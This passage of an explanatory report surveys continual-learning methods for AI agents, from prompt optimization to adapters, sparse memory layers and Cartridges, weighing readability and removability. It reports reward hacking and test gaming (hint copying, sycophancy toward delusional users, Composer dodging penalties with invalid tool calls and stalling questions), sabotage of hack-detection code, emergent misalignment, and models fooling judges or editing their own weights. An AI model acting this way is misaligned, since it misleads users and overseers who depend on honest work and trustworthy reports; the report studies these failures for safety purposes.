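| Answer to skeptics | No scientific evidence; cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue | The answer for everyone |
| Answer to believers | Credible evidence; cite covert surveillance, embedded technology and quantum mechanics | Gone |
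| Advice | Therapy for skeptics, encryption or shielding for believers | Professional-sounding advice such as therapy |

In the experiments, the researchers shortened and cleaned prompts separately, and they combined the steps here only as an illustration. Cleaning generally reduced hacking and, as expected, lowered the flawed reward, since hacking raises that reward. True performance, measured by what the researchers wanted, generally rose. An optimized prompt usually mixes legitimate advice with the hack, and cleaning keeps the legitimate advice.

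A person could also clean the prompt, because a run of GEPA produces only one. But someone still has to consider whether the remaining instructions make sense. The cleaned sycophancy prompt suits an environment where every user has a false or speculative belief, but in a real product it might lead the model to dismiss a user who has good reason to worry about surveillance.

Developers who plan to train the weights can first use prompt optimization to check the reward. They could run GEPA in the environment, read the resulting prompt and fix any flaw it exploits. In Hinted MMLU they would remove the hints from the questions, and in Word Chain they would hide the model's comments on its own work from the grader. The prompts also describe harmless incentives. In Targeted Sycophancy, the prompts often included advice to refer skeptical users to mental health professionals, because the reward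 for answers to these users partly depended on suggesting that they talk to a human.

### What a readable prompt can leave out

The cleaning model sometimes deleted the main description of a hack but left other phrases that still caused some hacking. In one version of the multiple-choice task, the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers left in the prompt could also cause hacking.

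In these cases the model still hacked less than before cleaning. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such odd phrases and ask what they are for. This seems reasonable for a prompt of a page or two, but not for a memory with thousands of notes.

Even a reader who notices an odd phrase may not be able to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, and it kept the original instruction to end with the answer in a fixed format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of replacing it with a number.

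A prompt may also omit a hack that the model already used. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions called for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no self-criticism even before GEPA changed anything, so the optimized prompt didn't need to discourage self-criticism. The researchers solved this by asking the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They suggest that a developer who wants to know whether a reward encourages hacking may have to start with a model that doesn't already hack. That could be difficult, because most current models have already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

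GEPA also missed some of what reinforcement learning found. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained model. The reward was flawed, so part of the gap may come from the trained model hacking it more, rather than from the prompts lacking useful ability. GEPA may have missed strategies because it makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, and because some strategies are hard to express in words.

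To narrow the gap, the researchers gave GEPA sample attempts by a teacher, a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. This improved GEPA's results even when it was given only the teacher's answers without its reasoning, so the teacher could be a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The abstract describes the approach as combining the performance of reinforcement learning with the interpretability of prompts. That somewhat overstates the result, because the teacher only partly closed the gap. Still, a developer could use a trained model as a teacher to get a partial description of what that model has learned.

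### Long, repetitive and test-gaming prompts

A text can also be hard to read because of its length. GEPA does fairly well here, producing prompts up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an earlier method that adds worked examples to the instructions.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) examined the quality of optimized prompts as well as their scores. It tested TextGrad, in which a language model criticizes the outputs and revises the prompt accordingly, on 148 prompts with exact requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences. The revised prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals. In one case, TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long and the prompt from the paper's own method, also called PrefPO, was 350, yet both met the requirements every time. On another set of tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive.

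Many prompts also gamed the test by restricting answers more than the user wanted. When a user asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words the user had never mentioned. These restrictions make answers more likely to pass, but the test doesn't measure whether the answers are any good.

A language model acting as judge found this kind of gaming in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had changed, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute rates. The test did not include GEPA, which looks for one prompt to use with every input, whereas each task here needed its own.

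In PrefPO, one model compares the answers that two prompts produced, without seeing the prompts, and explains which answers are better. Another model then rewrites the losing prompt. Singhal and colleagues suspect that this leads to more cautious edits, because it is easier to compare two answers than to score either one accurately.

They also tried a stricter limit on edits than any other they tested, instructing PrefPO to change as little as possible. The average prompt then grew to 2.2 times its original length, compared with 4.7 times without the instruction, and the judge found gaming in 31% of cases. But the share of tasks on which the model met every requirement in all 20 runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%. TextGrad reached 84.5%, only slightly better than ordinary PrefPO, despite its much longer prompts. Sixteen human raters also preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's overall, though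 they often disagreed with one another.

Wahi gives an example of gaming in a working product. Changing the prompt raised a judging model's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Someone reviewing that prompt could easily have mistaken the vocabulary for ordinary style guidance. Measuring precision revealed the problem because the prompt had not been optimized for precision.

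A limit on the size of a prompt or of each edit does not solve this, because it does not directly limit behaviour. Wahi measures how far a system has moved from the original by KL divergence, which is zero when both give every answer with the same probability and grows as their answers differ:

d(π, π₀) = average over tasks x of KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

Here π₀ is the original system and π is the changed one. If a developer keeps the prompt unchanged, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, the distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Capping the length of a prompt gives no useful bound on this distance.

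### Safety-critical lessons in text and the rest in weights

A developer might want an agent to learn through both text and weights, since text is easier to inspect and weights can hold skills that are hard to describe. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the LessWrong sequence on continual learning, expresses doubt that prompt optimization could handle everything an agent learns on the job. It suggests using prompts for the updates that matter most for safety, and training the weights with reinforcement learning for the performance that prompts can't provide.

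The invoice agent could keep its rules in a prompt that the bookkeeper reviews, including whom it may pay and when it must ask for approval. It could learn to read bad handwriting or recognize suspicious invoices through changes to its weights. Misreading handwriting can still be expensive, but a written explanation of how the agent recognizes a seven would be of little use to the bookkeeper.

The post proposes the split as a research project and reports no test of it. Biddulph and Carroll's work with teachers uses both methods on the same task but doesn't divide the learning between them. The trained teacher only supplies examples, and the final system is the original model with a better prompt.

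It may be hard to keep the two kinds of learning apart. Suppose the firm rewards its agent for processing invoices quickly. The prompt requires approval for large payments, but asking for approval takes time, so training could change the weights in a way that makes the agent ignore that rule. The bookkeeper would still see the correct rule in the prompt. To test the proposal, researchers could train a system in both ways on a flawed reward, delete the instructions that exploit the flaw from the prompt, and check whether the system still exploits it. If it does, training has stored the behavior in the weights too.

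Someone would also have to decide in advance which lessons are safety-critical. That is easy for payment limits but harder for an apparently harmless habit such as agreeing with users, which becomes dangerous when a user is delusional.

The forum post *What if parameter updates were text* proposes a different way to combine text with weight updates, called Advice String Distillation, in which every update comes with a piece of written advice. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model to act as if the advice were in its context when it isn't. Reading the advice should give a person a fairly good idea of how the update will change the model. A developer could also remove the unwanted parts of an optimized prompt and then distill the rest into the weights, so that the model no longer has to read a long prompt for every task.

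This would make weight updates easier to understand, but the advice only describes what the training should teach, and the model might learn something else as well. Deleting the advice after training would not undo the update, because the weights have already changed.

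## The case for learning in the weights

Researchers who want agents to learn in their weights accept some loss of readability because they think some of what an agent needs to learn can't be written down as notes.

### Whole new fields and automatic skills

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that people who work on language models define continual learning too narrowly. He thinks they worry about models losing track of information, when the harder task is to build new knowledge. Systems like AlphaZero do this. AlphaZero began with random weights and became an expert at board games by playing against itself, with no expert games to copy. Byrnes also compares continual learning to twenty years in a career, arguing that no set of scratchpads would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2,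 a language model from 2019, into GPT-5.

Anthropic's chief executive has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing such a datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years. Real geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. To judge whether models with fixed weights could do the same, he considers the easier task of criticizing and building on a completely unfamiliar science, given a giant textbook on it in the context window. He is confident that a model would fail. If he is right, the model has little chance of developing a new science itself.

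A single new fact, such as how a supplier writes dates, connects to things the model already knows. But in an unfamiliar science, each term is defined by other unfamiliar terms, and the model has to handle them all at once without having seen them used. The developer of a model trained only on texts from before 1900 could put the main papers on quantum mechanics into its context, or train it on a century of physics. Training seems much more likely to produce a useful physicist.

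Byrnes doubts that a model can acquire long-term learning by imitation, even though its training data contains so much writing by people who were learning something. In another example, a developer shows a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a record of a reinforcement-learning program playing the video game Breakout, badly at first and then better over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it continue from there. The program improved because a learning rule kept changing its weights. Since the transformer's own weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. Byrnes accepts that this can work for a few steps, but over millions he thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm would produce is to run it.

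The argument is most convincing for work that takes years and leads far from the training data. It matters less for an agent learning a company's procedures, which mostly consist of familiar ideas. It also doesn't show that training the weights would succeed. Byrnes leaves open whether anyone can build a language model that learns a new field by training itself. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that language models already seem to have reached new insights in mathematics without this ability, even if a mathematician might learn a new area more efficiently.

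A more ordinary argument is that training could make skills automatic, as practice does for people. The first time the invoice agent sees a fraudulent invoice, it may have to reason at length about the letterhead and the bank details. A note lets it repeat that reasoning later, but it has to find the note, read it and work through it every time, and a skill that depends on twenty notes needs all twenty in its context. An experienced bookkeeper sees immediately that something is wrong and can concentrate on a harder question, such as who in the firm approved the payment. Training could make the early steps automatic for the agent too, so that it can build further skills on them. But if the agent recognizes fraud without reasoning in words, a monitor has no reasoning to read.

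### Engram's plan for a model per team

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin founded the company Engram to bring this kind of learning to ordinary offices. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training a model on a team's documents, conversations and feedback until it holds as much knowledge of the company as an employee gains in several years. Engram trains a separate model for each team, often using adapters, and is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey.

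Biderman expects that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. Searching and rereading that much text would be expensive and confusing for an agent. Some knowledge, such as a company's priorities, may not be in any single document, but a model can learn it by training on many documents. Biderman says the model can then use 100 tokens to answer a question on which the best general models would use 100,000. He puts the overall saving at up to 100-fold, although this example implies a 1,000-fold saving. Both figures come from a founder describing his own product, and they leave out the computing power needed for training.

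Lin argues that a model needs some facts stored in its weights before it can combine them into more complex ideas, just as a person who has to look up every basic fact can't get very far in a chain of reasoning. Biderman thinks that if OpenAI had a week to prepare a model for a mathematics olympiad, it would turn the textbooks into training data and train the model on them, rather than build a catalogue for the model to consult.

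Neither founder wants to get rid of notes. Biderman says the hard part is deciding what belongs in the weights and what can stay outside, and he admits that facts that change often are difficult to train in. This resembles the earlier proposal to keep safety-critical lessons in text, but Engram divides lessons by usefulness rather than safety. Sometimes both criteria would put the same lesson in text, such as a payment limit, which matters for safety and changes from time to time.

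Mowshowitz objected that frequent releases of better models would force companies to keep retraining. Biderman accepts that general models eventually catch up on most specialized tasks, but he expects a model that has learned a team's work to be more useful for the three to six months before they do. Whether the advantage is worth paying for depends on how cheaply Engram can retrain. Engram also needs access to the weights, so its method is easiest to use with open models.

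### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor already trains a model on what its users do. Its Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types, and the company used reinforcement learning to make Tab offer a suggestion only when the programmer is likely enough to accept it. According to a case study by ZenML, which collects examples of language models in commercial use, each round of deployment and data collection took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

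In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how Cursor applies a similar approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It works out how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
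4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because reinforcement learning works best on data from the version of the model it is training. Feedback on an older version may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes.

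Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. The improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and it responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy enough to require very large batches of data. A firm with ten employees could not produce billions of tokens in an afternoon, so for now the method suits a model that many customers share better than a personal one.

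Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, so Cursor still follows the old order of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, and repeats it several times a day. Automated tests can keep up, but an outside evaluator who needs three weeks to study a model would finish long after Cursor had replaced it.

The post also describes two cases of reward hacking. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

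Prompt optimization might have produced a sentence such as "ask a question when an edit is risky", but Cursor had to infer the behavior from a falling line on a chart. Jackson and colleagues argue that, if the reward captures what users want, real users make hacks easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. Programmers will notice a missing edit but may overlook a security flaw.

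### Turning a correction into training

A reward measures how well a model did. A user's reply often also includes advice, such as "you should have checked the file first". In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a model on both the assessment and the advice, and tested it with the agent program OpenClaw.

After each reply, a judging model votes +1, 0 or −1 on the agent's previous action, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it rewrites the correction as a short hint, such as "Check the file before editing it." The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each word of its answer. Training then moves the model toward those probabilities when the hint is absent. Researchers call this hindsight-guided distillation because the teacher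 is a copy of the model that has been given the hint.

Each update reduces the sum of two losses, which by default have equal weight:

total loss = loss from the reward + loss from the hint

The reward is available after every turn that the judge scores. The hint carries information about each word, but only some replies contain one.

A vague hint can change the model's probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. The system therefore compares several hints. For each position in the answer, it counts how many of the model's four most likely tokens without the hint are also among the four most likely with it, and it picks the hint with the greatest overlap. It also caps how much the change in any one token's probability can contribute to an update. These limits keep a single update small, but many small updates in the same direction can still add up.

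Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users who shared one small model: a student doing mathematics homework, an assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. The assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" No user stated these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first answer was right three times in a row.

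The combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for rewards alone and 29.7 for hints alone. It also beat two memory systems that leave the weights unchanged, which needed 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. That lead disappeared when the model learned from each user separately. A user could have written down any of these preferences in one sentence. The experiment therefore measures how quickly an agent picks up simple habits, which are far from the expertise Byrnes has in mind.

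### Blocks that update at different speeds

Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights in each cycle. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that different parts of a network should learn at different speeds. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes this as sorting the parts of a model into levels by how often their weights change. Today's transformers have only two extremes. The attention layers respond to every new token but keep nothing once the context is gone, while the feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change at all after release.

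The paper replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks. A block with interval C collects proposed changes and applies them only at every C-th step:

- if step i is a multiple of C: new weights = old weights − sum of the changes proposed over the last C steps
- otherwise: new weights = old weights

For example, one block might update every hundred tokens, the next every ten thousand and the last every million. When new material overwrites something in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it. The design also links the blocks' starting weights through training, so a fast block can recover knowledge it has lost.

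Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models to this design and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The models then had to learn new categories in sequence, including 77 types of question that bank customers ask. They did better than both ordinary Llama 3 models that learned from their context and two established methods for continual learning. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of their ability to translate Manchu when they learned Kalamang, while a version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

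Updating the slowest block more often helps the model adapt but makes it remember less over the long term. In one variant of the design, the blocks return to their starting values at the end of each context, so what they learned would not last into the next session. People cannot read what any of the blocks has learned, however often it updates.

Researchers are also trying to have models edit weights directly, without training. A November 2026 preprint, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), reports that a model with 27 billion weights examined and changed some of its own. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under the main protocol. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The preprint recommends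 that a person approve every model made this way. Earlier that month, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit just 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### When narrow training changes a model's values

Data from deployment can contain lessons that a developer would have left out. The student in Wang and colleagues' experiment disliked bold text because it would reveal that an AI had done the homework. The student's feedback trained the shared model to help hide this, and the same weights then served the assistant who graded the work. The method cannot distinguish this lesson from the teacher's lesson about being warm.

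Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, a result known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

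The researchers also trained a model on similar flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions than on the code itself. This is only partly reassuring for an agent that learns from its work. The agent gets data like that of the second experiment when a user knowingly asks for a quick, insecure script, but data more like that of the first when a user rewards it for flawed code without noticing the flaw.

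The experiment used thousands of examples of the same bad behaviour, whereas most of what a deployed agent does is presumably harmless. A developer would also probably notice a model whose answers call for enslaving people. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, comes closer to real conditions. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where such cheating was possible and which Anthropic had used for its own models.

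As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations its training didn't cover. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who retested it only in conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

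One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, presumably because cheating no longer implied bad intentions. The researchers gave the model the knowledge it needed to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often a model would learn to cheat on its own. But Composer found its two hacks without such help. Cursor reports that it corrected the rewards, but not whether learning the hacks changed Composer's behaviour in other ways.

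### Character training and the effect of scale

Developers could respond by training a model's character along with its skills. In character training, a model learns from examples and judgements based on a written description of how it should behave. A developer could continue this training as the model learns, and have the model check whether each new lesson fits its existing values. Similarly, an honest salesperson who discovers that a lie would close a deal does not usually become a liar, because their existing values influence what they learn from the experience.

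However, character training may work only because the model is still close to the human writing it learned from. In that writing, people who promise to be honest are more likely to be honest, so a description of an honest assistant helps to produce one. The further new training moves the weights, the less a developer can count on this connection. A separate judge with fixed weights would not drift, but a model under strong pressure to satisfy the judge may learn to fool it, and weak pressure may not correct the model's drift fast enough. This objection is serious for a system that spends years inventing new sciences, but less so for one like Composer, which keeps doing much the same work.

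Lampinen argues that model size and pretraining reduce forgetting, which is somewhat reassuring. In wider networks, the weight changes for one task are sparser and interfere less with other tasks, and pretraining helps more in larger models. He expects ordinary precautions to help further, such as training only some of the weights or penalizing changes that move too far from the original model.

This is good evidence about abilities, but emergent misalignment is a different problem from forgetting. Betley and colleagues' model still had its earlier knowledge, but it had generalized broadly from narrow data. The effect was stronger in GPT-4o than in the smaller open models they tested, so scale may protect a model's abilities without protecting its values.

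Lampinen thinks the greater weakness is that language models still build poorly on what they have learned, considering how much they have been trained on. A person who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better because of it. He suggests that it may be enough to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, looks them up when it needs them and later trains on them. As with Advice String Distillation, people could then read the lessons before the model trained on them.

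## Putting learned weights in separate parts that can be inspected and removed

When Cursor retrains Composer, each new lesson can affect all of the model's weights, so nobody can later remove one lesson and keep the rest. A developer can avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing what the model learns in a separate set of weights. People can't read the added weights the way they read a note, but they know where those weights are and can often remove them.

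### Adapters

The best-known separate part is the adapter. A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of such a matrix, W, directly. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, freezes W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, 1/256 as many as W contains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses the same values as its example, gives the general rule that the adapter for one matrix has rank × (inputs + outputs) numbers.

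When a list of 4,096 numbers reaches this layer, the model multiplies it by W as before. It also multiplies the list by A, which reduces it to 8 numbers, and then by B, which expands those 8 back to 4,096. The layer's output is the sum of the two results.

To remove the adapter, the developer leaves out the second calculation. Since W' − BA = W, and training never changed W, the model is then exactly what it was before. If the invoice agent had stored what it learned about its supplier's dates in an adapter, the firm could remove that lesson this way, but it would also remove everything else stored in the adapter.

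This works only if the developer keeps the adapter separate. Many developers merge it, adding BA to W and saving only the sum, because this avoids extra computation when the model runs. To undo a merge, they need a saved copy of W, or a copy of A and B to subtract, and subtraction can leave small rounding errors. Removing the adapter also won't restore the original model if someone has trained W since adding it. If a second adapter was trained while the first was attached, the second may not work properly after the first is removed.

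Developers mostly use adapters to save money. *LoRA* reports that its method reduced the number of weights to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. Because adapters can also be removed, developers who use them to save money get this ability even if they aren't concerned with safety.

An adapter can be removed, but its small number of weights doesn't limit its effect on the model while it is in place. The product BA has as many entries as W, and all of them can differ from zero, so the adapter takes part in processing every word the model reads. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason adapters don't solve the problem of forgetting in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. The rank doesn't limit the size of the change either. If training made every number in B ten times larger, the adapter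 would change the layer's output ten times as much and still have rank 8.

### Changing a few slots in a memory layer

Jessy Lin, one of Engram's founders, worked on a design that changes fewer numbers at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a memory layer replaces one of the feedforward blocks. The layer is a table of a million slots, each holding two lists of numbers, a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the keys that match it best and mixes their values into its output. It makes four such lookups per token, each using 32 slots, so a token uses at most 128 of the million slots.

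It might seem enough to train whichever slots the new text uses. Lin and colleagues tried this, and the model still forgot a lot, probably because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. They therefore looked for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. Their score for a slot is:

score = share of the new text's lookups that go to the slot × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

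Here N is the number of batches of ordinary text they used for comparison (1,000), and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words most characteristic of a document.

Suppose one slot receives 2% of the lookups but appears in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.002. Another slot receives 0.5% of the lookups but appears in 10 ordinary batches, so its score is about 0.023. The method ranks the second slot higher, even though the new text uses it less.

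At each training step, the method updates only the values in the highest-scoring slots, leaving their keys and the rest of the model unchanged. For single facts, 500 slots were enough.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then measured how well it still answered a different set of factual questions, called NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with an adapter, but only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used a different training algorithm from the other two, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but it also forgot less when all three used the same one.

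Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers to a finished model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. To check for forgetting, they measured its accuracy on trivia questions and its perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well).

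| | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Adapter | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory finetuning caused almost no forgetting, but it gained only about half as much on the exam as the other methods. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, while Gupta and colleagues added theirs to a network already trained without one. The results were much worse when they removed the original feedforward blocks to make room, with trivia accuracy falling to about 18 to 21% and the exam score rising by one point. The version in the table keeps those blocks, which makes the model about 10% larger.

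Both models are very small by current standards, and both studies mostly tested factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues hope the method will also help agents get better at programming, but they did not test this. Gupta and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the benefit comes from changing few slots and how much from the preparatory training their memory layers needed.

The changes also accumulate. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, each step changed at most 1.4 million numbers, compared with 9 million for the adapter. But different steps changed different slots, so up to 44 million numbers could change over the whole run. An agent that learned this way for months might alter most of its table.

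To remove a single fact, a developer would have to know which slots hold it. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that a model used both when it read several versions of a fact and when it answered a question about it. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. The model often used the shared slots when processing the names in a sentence, which suggests that a fact has a roughly identifiable location in the table.

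However, they could find the address only because they already knew the fact. A bookkeeper who wants to know what the invoice agent learned overnight would get a list of slot numbers. The developer could make the list more useful by recording which invoice led to each change and saving the old values so that someone could restore them. But if the agent has since used the same slots for another lesson, restoring the old values would also damage that lesson.

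### Turning documents into Cartridges

Cartridges leave the model's weights and its architecture unchanged. The key-value cache that a model fills as it reads becomes very large for long documents, because it holds a key and a value for each token in every attention layer. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a much shorter cache that has nearly the same effect as the full one:

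1. Split the documents into pieces that the model can easily read.
2. Show the model one piece, have it write a question about the piece, and have a second copy of the model answer.
3. Create a Cartridge of a chosen length, starting from the ordinary cache for the first part of the documents.
4. Give the model the Cartridge without the piece of text, and adjust the Cartridge until the model predicts the words of the question and answer as it would with the text in front of it.

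Step 4 minimizes the following sum, where Z is the Cartridge:

sum over all words of KL(predictions with the text ‖ predictions with Z)

When the researchers left out the questions and trained a Cartridge only to predict the text of the documents, it could recite them almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of request.

Across several tests, Cartridges worked as well as putting the full documents in context and used 38.6 times less memory. With a small Llama model, training one took about 30 minutes on a server with eight high-end chips. That time is worthwhile for a manual that a whole company consults, but much too long for a correction that a bookkeeper makes in passing.

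Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained adapters on the same material, and found that the adapters reduced the model's accuracy on an unrelated test of general knowledge much more than Cartridges did. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%.

A firm could train one Cartridge for each supplier and delete it when the contract ends, but the model would need to be able to use several Cartridges at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model could combine two Cartridges trained separately on the annual reports of two companies. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) found that combining Cartridges failed with the records of 20 fictional patients. The model answered 73.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with only the relevant patient's Cartridge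 loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, when guessing would give 20%.

Training the Cartridges together largely fixed this. In a quarter of the training examples, the model had the relevant Cartridge and a random selection of others loaded, which trained the Cartridges to work in combination. Accuracy with all 20 loaded then rose to 77.8%, still below the 87.4% that the model reached when it read the relevant patient's record as text.

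The same experiment gives some direct evidence about removal. When the researchers loaded only some of the Cartridges, the model answered 78 to 87% of questions correctly if the patient's Cartridge was present and 27 to 31% if it was missing. A model with no records got 37.5%. The remaining Cartridges apparently held little that could make up for the missing one, although the researchers had trained them together. Joint training does make the Cartridges less independent than separate files, and a new patient's Cartridge might need further training alongside the old ones.

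A Cartridge may also lose part of its document. On questions about tables in financial reports, accuracy was 66.8% with the full text, 62.7% with a Cartridge half as long, and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long. On questions about technical support documents, accuracy barely fell even with a Cartridge a hundredth as long. A developer who keeps the source document therefore knows what the Cartridge was supposed to learn, but not which parts it retained.

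In a first look inside Cartridges, Diaz (2025, *Learned Structure in Cartridges*) found that training changes the keys very little and the values a great deal. He suggested that the keys direct the model's attention while the values hold most of the content. To test this, he replaced the keys in a Cartridge about patients with those from one about a financial report. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 68 of 200 questions correctly, down from 76. With Qwen3 4B and keys from a Cartridge about a research paper, the score fell from 71 to 57. This gives researchers an idea of where to look for the content, but it doesn't translate the values into words.

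Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive information in a Cartridge may be difficult to audit or redact, and that nobody knows how much of it someone could extract. If a patient asks a hospital to delete one paragraph of a record, an employee can delete it from a text file immediately, but to remove it from a Cartridge the hospital would have to edit the document and retrain the Cartridge. The problem gets worse if an agent makes Cartridges from its own past work, because the source is then a long log that probably nobody has read.

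### What can be removed and what can be read

The table applies the four questions about memory from the start of the report to these designs.

| | Adapter | Sparse memory slots | Cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in storage | Two thin matrices for each matrix they modify | Values in a large table inside the model | Keys and values trained from known documents |
| Retrieval | None: it affects every calculation while attached | The model matches each token to slots, and a program can record which ones | A search or a person selects which Cartridges to load, and attention does the rest |
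| Detachable | Yes, as a whole, if W stayed frozen and nobody merged it | Only by restoring saved values, which may also affect other lessons | Yes, one Cartridge at a time |
| Reasoning in words | Not required | Not required | Not required |

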